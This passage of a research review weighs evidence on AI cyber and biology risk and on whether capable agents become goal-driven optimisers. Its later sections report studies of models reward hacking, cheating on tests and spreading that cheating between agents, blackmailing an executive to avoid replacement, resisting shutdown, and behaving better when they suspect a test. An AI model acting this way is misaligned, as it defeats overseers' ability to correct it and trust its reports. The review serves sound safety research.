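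A pause would help if continued work made it easier for others to catch up, through theft, leaks or hints about where to look. If rivals were close behind, though, a pause would do harm because defenders would lose their early warning. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too. But both have unusually strong models, so this is weaker evidence about laboratories further behind. The announcement may also have encouraged others to search, which a pause can't undo.

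Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move to the new standards several years from now, but they now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Other organisations may not be able to move so fast. If openly available models reach the same ability in a year, any organisation that keeps to an old schedule could be exposed for years.

### How long defenders need

When a software company publishes a fix, it also gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Suppose a hospital takes 14 days to install updates. If an attacker needs 30 days to turn a fix into an attack, the hospital is safe. If AI cuts that to one day, the hospital is exposed for 13 days, even though it installs updates as quickly as before.

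The number of fixes is rising too. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Each fix removes a flaw that attackers could use, but it also creates work for whoever has to install it. The Record reported that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had already warned of a "patch wave".

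The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to benefit attackers more than defenders in the short term. Autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on, and the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. An attacker loses little if 99 attempts fail, but a defensive system that wrongly shuts down a hospital's records may do as much damage as a criminal. Defenders have one advantage for now, because attackers' agents are noisy and easy to detect. The NCSC warns that this could change if developers of the agents' frameworks prioritise stealth.

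These findings qualify Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about defence. Defenders may still win in the end, because AI can help them find old flaws and fix them permanently. But during the transition people have to install the fixes, and many schools, councils and small firms have few staff to do it.

Open models make the transition harder because nobody can recall them. Developers often compare a new model with those already available to estimate the "marginal risk" of releasing it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a small trial of this kind, in which novices used either Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3 to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. Such a comparison is reasonable for a single release, but small increases compound over many releases. If each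 new model gives 20 per cent more help than the last, ten releases increase the help about sixfold, even though every developer can say that its own model changed little.

ABC-Bench suggests that screening of DNA orders needs to improve as agents become more capable. Some developers withhold specialised biology tools to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, keeping a tool private will delay misuse for less time than its developers expect.

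### More harm is not yet catastrophic harm

The Federation of American Scientists' report *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. The autumn attacks are evidence that AI has raised the threat by enabling more people to attack more often. If the number of attacks doubles and nothing else changes, the expected harm doubles, but the worst single attack is no worse than before. If each attack did $1 million of damage, it would take a million of them to reach Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion, and even that is far short of the collapse of civilisation.

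Separate break-ins would add up to a catastrophe only if something connected them, for example if attackers disabled electricity, water and hospitals in many countries at once and kept them down for longer than people could manage without them. The reported downtime and stolen access don't come close to this. The cryptographic weaknesses are more worrying, because a broken standard endangers everyone who uses it, not just one company. But there is no public evidence that anyone has used these weaknesses in an attack.

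By contrast, a successful biological attack could kill a very large number of people, but the trials haven't shown that AI enables a novice to carry one out. Even the participants who completed the central laboratory tasks did them separately, with equipment and materials that somebody else supplied. They didn't make or spread a dangerous pathogen. To cause human extinction, an attack would also have to reach the isolated communities that RAND considered very difficult to kill.

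## Whether agency and single-minded optimisation come with capability

In the computer attacks of autumn 2026, AI agents chose their own next steps, but people had decided to attack. This leaves open whether AI systems become agents as they become more capable, and whether those agents push a single objective as far as it will go. The total-optimisation scenario requires both, and the evidence for the first is much better than for the second.

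### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to agents. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people.

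GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

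The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In the January version of its test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about the human times changes the estimated doubling time by less than 10 per cent but could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in about four months.

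Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for a plan that must not fail. Suppose an agent with a 40-hour horizon has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its chance of getting through *t* hours is then 0.5^(*t*/40). After about 70 minutes, this drops below 98 per cent, the chance of success that the system guarding the cup needed.

Real agents fail less evenly than this. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent can therefore be very reliable at some long tasks, but it couldn't rehearse a takeover to find out whether it would be reliable at that.

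The Remote Labor Index covers more varied work. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety built it from real freelance projects in fields such as software, design, architecture and data analysis. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent in November, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

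Agents do worse when a computer can't check the result. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong tried six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

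Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with figures from inside AI companies for how long a task AI agents can complete. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed constant, real work would lag behind the benchmark by about a year and a half at the current doubling rate. But Naam finds the gap is growing, so the lag could be much longer.

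### Where the agency comes from

These results show that capable systems can be good agents. But developers put a lot of work into making them agents, so the results don't show that a system becomes one just by becoming more intelligent.

A language model starts out predicting text. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that such a model isn't an optimiser, and that developers have to train it to act like one. Developers do this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The method works best when a computer can check success quickly, as in coding and mathematics. This probably explains much of why agents are much better at those tasks than at ones that need judgement.

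A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and runs the kind of loop that can turn a question-answering system into an agent. METR picks a scaffold for each model and adjusts it before the main test. The Center for AI Safety used stronger scaffolds in its mid-2026 round, so the rise from the previous best score of 4.17 per cent to 15.8 per cent reflects both better models and better scaffolds. The model matters, since GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3 per cent in the same round. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run old models with new scaffolds and new models with old ones.

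It is even harder to say how much agency comes from training on long tasks, because companies change that training along with everything else in a new model. Agency probably comes with capability mostly because developers want it and have become good at adding it. Bengio's non-agentic AI therefore remains possible in principle.

### Cheating to pass

An agent that pursued its score above everything else would presumably cheat, and many AI agents do. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. It cheated so often that its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. METR adds that prompt wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

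Reward hacking supports one part of the case for total optimisation, because it shows that training can produce the wrong aim. The models raised their scores in ways nobody wanted, much as the machine in the proxy example did. But they stopped once they had passed. A model that looks up the answer does less work, whereas the system guarding the cup used more and more resources for a tiny gain. Reward hacking is therefore little evidence of how far a system would go to pursue the wrong aim.

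Learning to cheat in training could still lead to worse behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic taught a model about ways of cheating and then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. When it began to cheat, it also began to do worse on every test of misalignment, including tests of whether it would deceive people, take harmful actions as an agent or sabotage a software project. Its training had not rewarded any of these behaviours.

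Two models that Anthropic had released, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no misalignment on the same tests. The experiment therefore shows that a narrow bad habit can spread to other behaviour, not that it usually does. It also doesn't show that a single goal drove all the model's bad behaviour. A person who starts cheating at work may begin lying at home without any plan connecting the two.

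### Protecting a goal and resisting shutdown

Other experiments test whether a model will act against people who try to replace it or switch it off. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) had 16 models handle email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Instructions forbidding this kind of behaviour reduced the figure to 37 per cent.

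Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, o3 still prevented it in 7 of 100 runs.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, suspected that models such as o3 resisted shutdown because they had received conflicting instructions and were trying to finish their problems, rather than because they wanted to survive. The resistance disappeared when the researchers stated plainly that the shutdown took priority. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade then tested more models and more wordings in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Some models still interfered despite explicit instructions not to, in up to 97 per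 cent of runs, though small changes in wording made a big difference.

Omohundro's chess robot also avoided being switched off only because it had a game to play, so a model that prevents shutdown to finish its maths fits his argument quite well. But instrumental convergence predicts that the resistance will persist when the wording changes, as long as the goal stays the same. The sensitivity to wording suggests that these models were confused about their instructions at least as often as they were protecting a goal.

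The most common objection is that the scenarios are contrived. In the blackmail scenario, the model has few other ways to keep its job and receives a secret at exactly the right moment. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming to the 1970s studies that claimed to have taught apes language, in which researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and used too few controls. Models may also detect that a scenario is artificial. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

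The objection is a good reason to ignore the rates, which don't show that 96 per cent of office assistants would blackmail their managers. It is weaker against the finding that models can do this without anyone asking them to. The difference between 55.1 and 6.5 per cent also counts partly against the objection, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer in artificial tests than it is.

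### A hot mess or a steady aim?

Hägele and colleagues ask what kind of mistakes AI systems make. A system with the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction every time. One that is merely a "hot mess" should go wrong differently each time. They separate the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the system's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. Suppose two agents have to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees. One sets it to 23 degrees every day, so its bias is 3, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 9. The other sets it to 17 on half the days and 23 on the rest. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance and mean squared error are both 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 per cent for the first agent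 and 100 per cent for the second.

They asked each model every question at least 30 times. The questions covered science, general knowledge, coding and safety. On all of them, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held within a single question. When a model happened to think about it for longer than usual, its errors were much less consistent, though its accuracy was about the same. On a question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, which is evidence against a settled wish to stay on.

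Within one family of open models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of increasing size to imitate an optimiser step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

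Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, the total-optimisation scenario becomes less likely as tasks get longer, which is the opposite of what its supporters expect.

One problem with going that far is that the measure is a share, so it can rise while a system becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 5 to 1 and variance falls from 5 to 3, error-incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, although the system has improved in both respects. A takeover depends on whether an agent is steady enough to carry out a long plan, which the share doesn't measure. Another problem is that the study's frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, date from 2025. Agents have since gone from tasks of a few hours to tasks of about a week, which they could hardly have done without making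 fewer random mistakes.

Varied answers don't necessarily mean varied goals. A chess engine that plays a different opening in every game still has the goal of winning each one. Hägele and colleagues score answers against a known correct result, so they can detect a steady goal only if it changes the answers. They accept that finding hidden goals is a different problem.

Randomness is also fairly easy to reduce. When they averaged several answers from one model, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. In the example above, averaging ten answers would cut variance from 3 to 0.3 and error-incoherence from 75 to about 23 per cent. The remaining errors would mostly point in the same direction. They note that an agent often can't do this in the real world, because it can't take an action ten times and keep the average. But it could compare ten plans before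 acting on one.

The study's most important limit, which the researchers themselves stress, is that its tasks had clear and correct objectives. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will learn to pursue it more accurately, and the researchers worry that this kind of bias would come to dominate. The study is therefore decent evidence against a system inventing its own goal and sticking to it, but not against one reliably pursuing a badly chosen reward.

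### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in groups, and a group can do things that none of its members would do alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the problem.

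Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7 per cent of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the tests. After that, the record did the rest:

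| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Nobody had instructed the agents to spread cheating, and nothing suggests that any of them was trying to. This resembles Critch's processes, which produce the same result whoever carries out the individual steps.

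Warnings helped if they came early. When the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning from an honest agent. When the record showed that the system had accepted it, 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, but they could also have learned from the record how to pass a test that no correct code could pass.

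Contagion isn't a general property of capable models, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a small software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it. In 200 runs across several set-ups, no agent cheated in the same way, but none of the 80 whose code contained the old cheat removed it. Because Mawer also used Anthropic's models, the absence of copying may have more to do with those models than with the difference between a project and a team. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

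Similar things have happened outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. A shared library automatically kept every proof the checker accepted, including fraudulent ones, and other agents learned from them. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents picked up bad behaviour from a shared message board. It cautions that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have caused less of the behaviour than it appears to have.

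Vaid's experiments also provide some evidence about how long an aim lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, barely above normal. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents given a second problem followed the rule. The habit seems to have depended mainly on the shared text rather than the model, so clearing the text was usually enough to end it.

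### Competent, persistent or power-seeking

Competence, lasting goals and the pursuit of total control are easy to confuse in an AI system. A competent agent finishes long tasks and copes with surprises. For example, it might run a customer's business well for a month. An agent with lasting goals carries the same aim from one task to the next and protects it when someone tries to change it. Such an agent might keep working to expand the business after the customer has moved it to another job. An agent that seeks total control gathers power until nobody can interfere with its objective, which in this example would mean also taking over the bank, the courts and the competitors.

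A system can seek total control without having lasting goals. The one guarding the cup, for example, had a goal that covered only a single week. Many people also have lasting goals without wanting to rule anyone. Evidence that a system fits one of these descriptions is therefore fairly weak evidence that it fits the others.

| Description | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Competent agent | Strong for work that a computer can check, weaker for work that needs judgement |
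| Has lasting goals | Some signs in staged scenarios and in a model that researchers had trained to cheat, but often gone after a change of wording or a fresh start |
| Seeks total control | None from these experiments, which show agents cheating on a task, keeping a job or avoiding a shutdown |

The empty last row is less reassuring than it looks, because today's agents couldn't take control of the world, so a sensible one would have no reason to try. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, which is a much smaller job than taking control of the world. MIRI would say that a system with such a goal would hide it until it could take control. That may be true, but someone who makes this argument can't also count the blackmail and the cheating as confirmation, because if good and bad behaviour both support a theory,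 neither does much to test it.

### What would count for or against

The most direct test of these views would copy the cup example. Researchers would give an agent a task it already completes 99 per cent of the time, along with access to money, computers or permissions that could slightly raise its success rate, and see how much it took. A competent agent with ordinary restraint would finish the task and leave the remaining resources alone. If agents took more and more for smaller and smaller gains, and did so more as models became more capable, that would be strong evidence for the total-optimisation scenario. The evidence would be stronger still if they kept what they had taken after the task was over.

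It would also support the claim if separate copies of a model, with no shared record and differently worded instructions, kept pursuing the same aim without being given it. Vaid's agents did roughly the opposite when they started afresh. A lasting aim should survive clear instructions to stop, so researchers should keep testing new models with the plainest wording possible, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did.

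The scenario would look less likely if agents that could manage a year's work still avoided taking power they didn't need, in situations they had good reason to believe were real. This would be stronger evidence if researchers could also examine the model's internal activity. Vaid did this on a small scale with an open model, Llama-3.1-8B. After the model saw a cheat being accepted, its internal activity moved about halfway towards the pattern it showed when told that cheating was allowed. A similar method that could reliably detect a long-term goal would help with concealment, because researchers would no longer have to rely on the system's outward behaviour.
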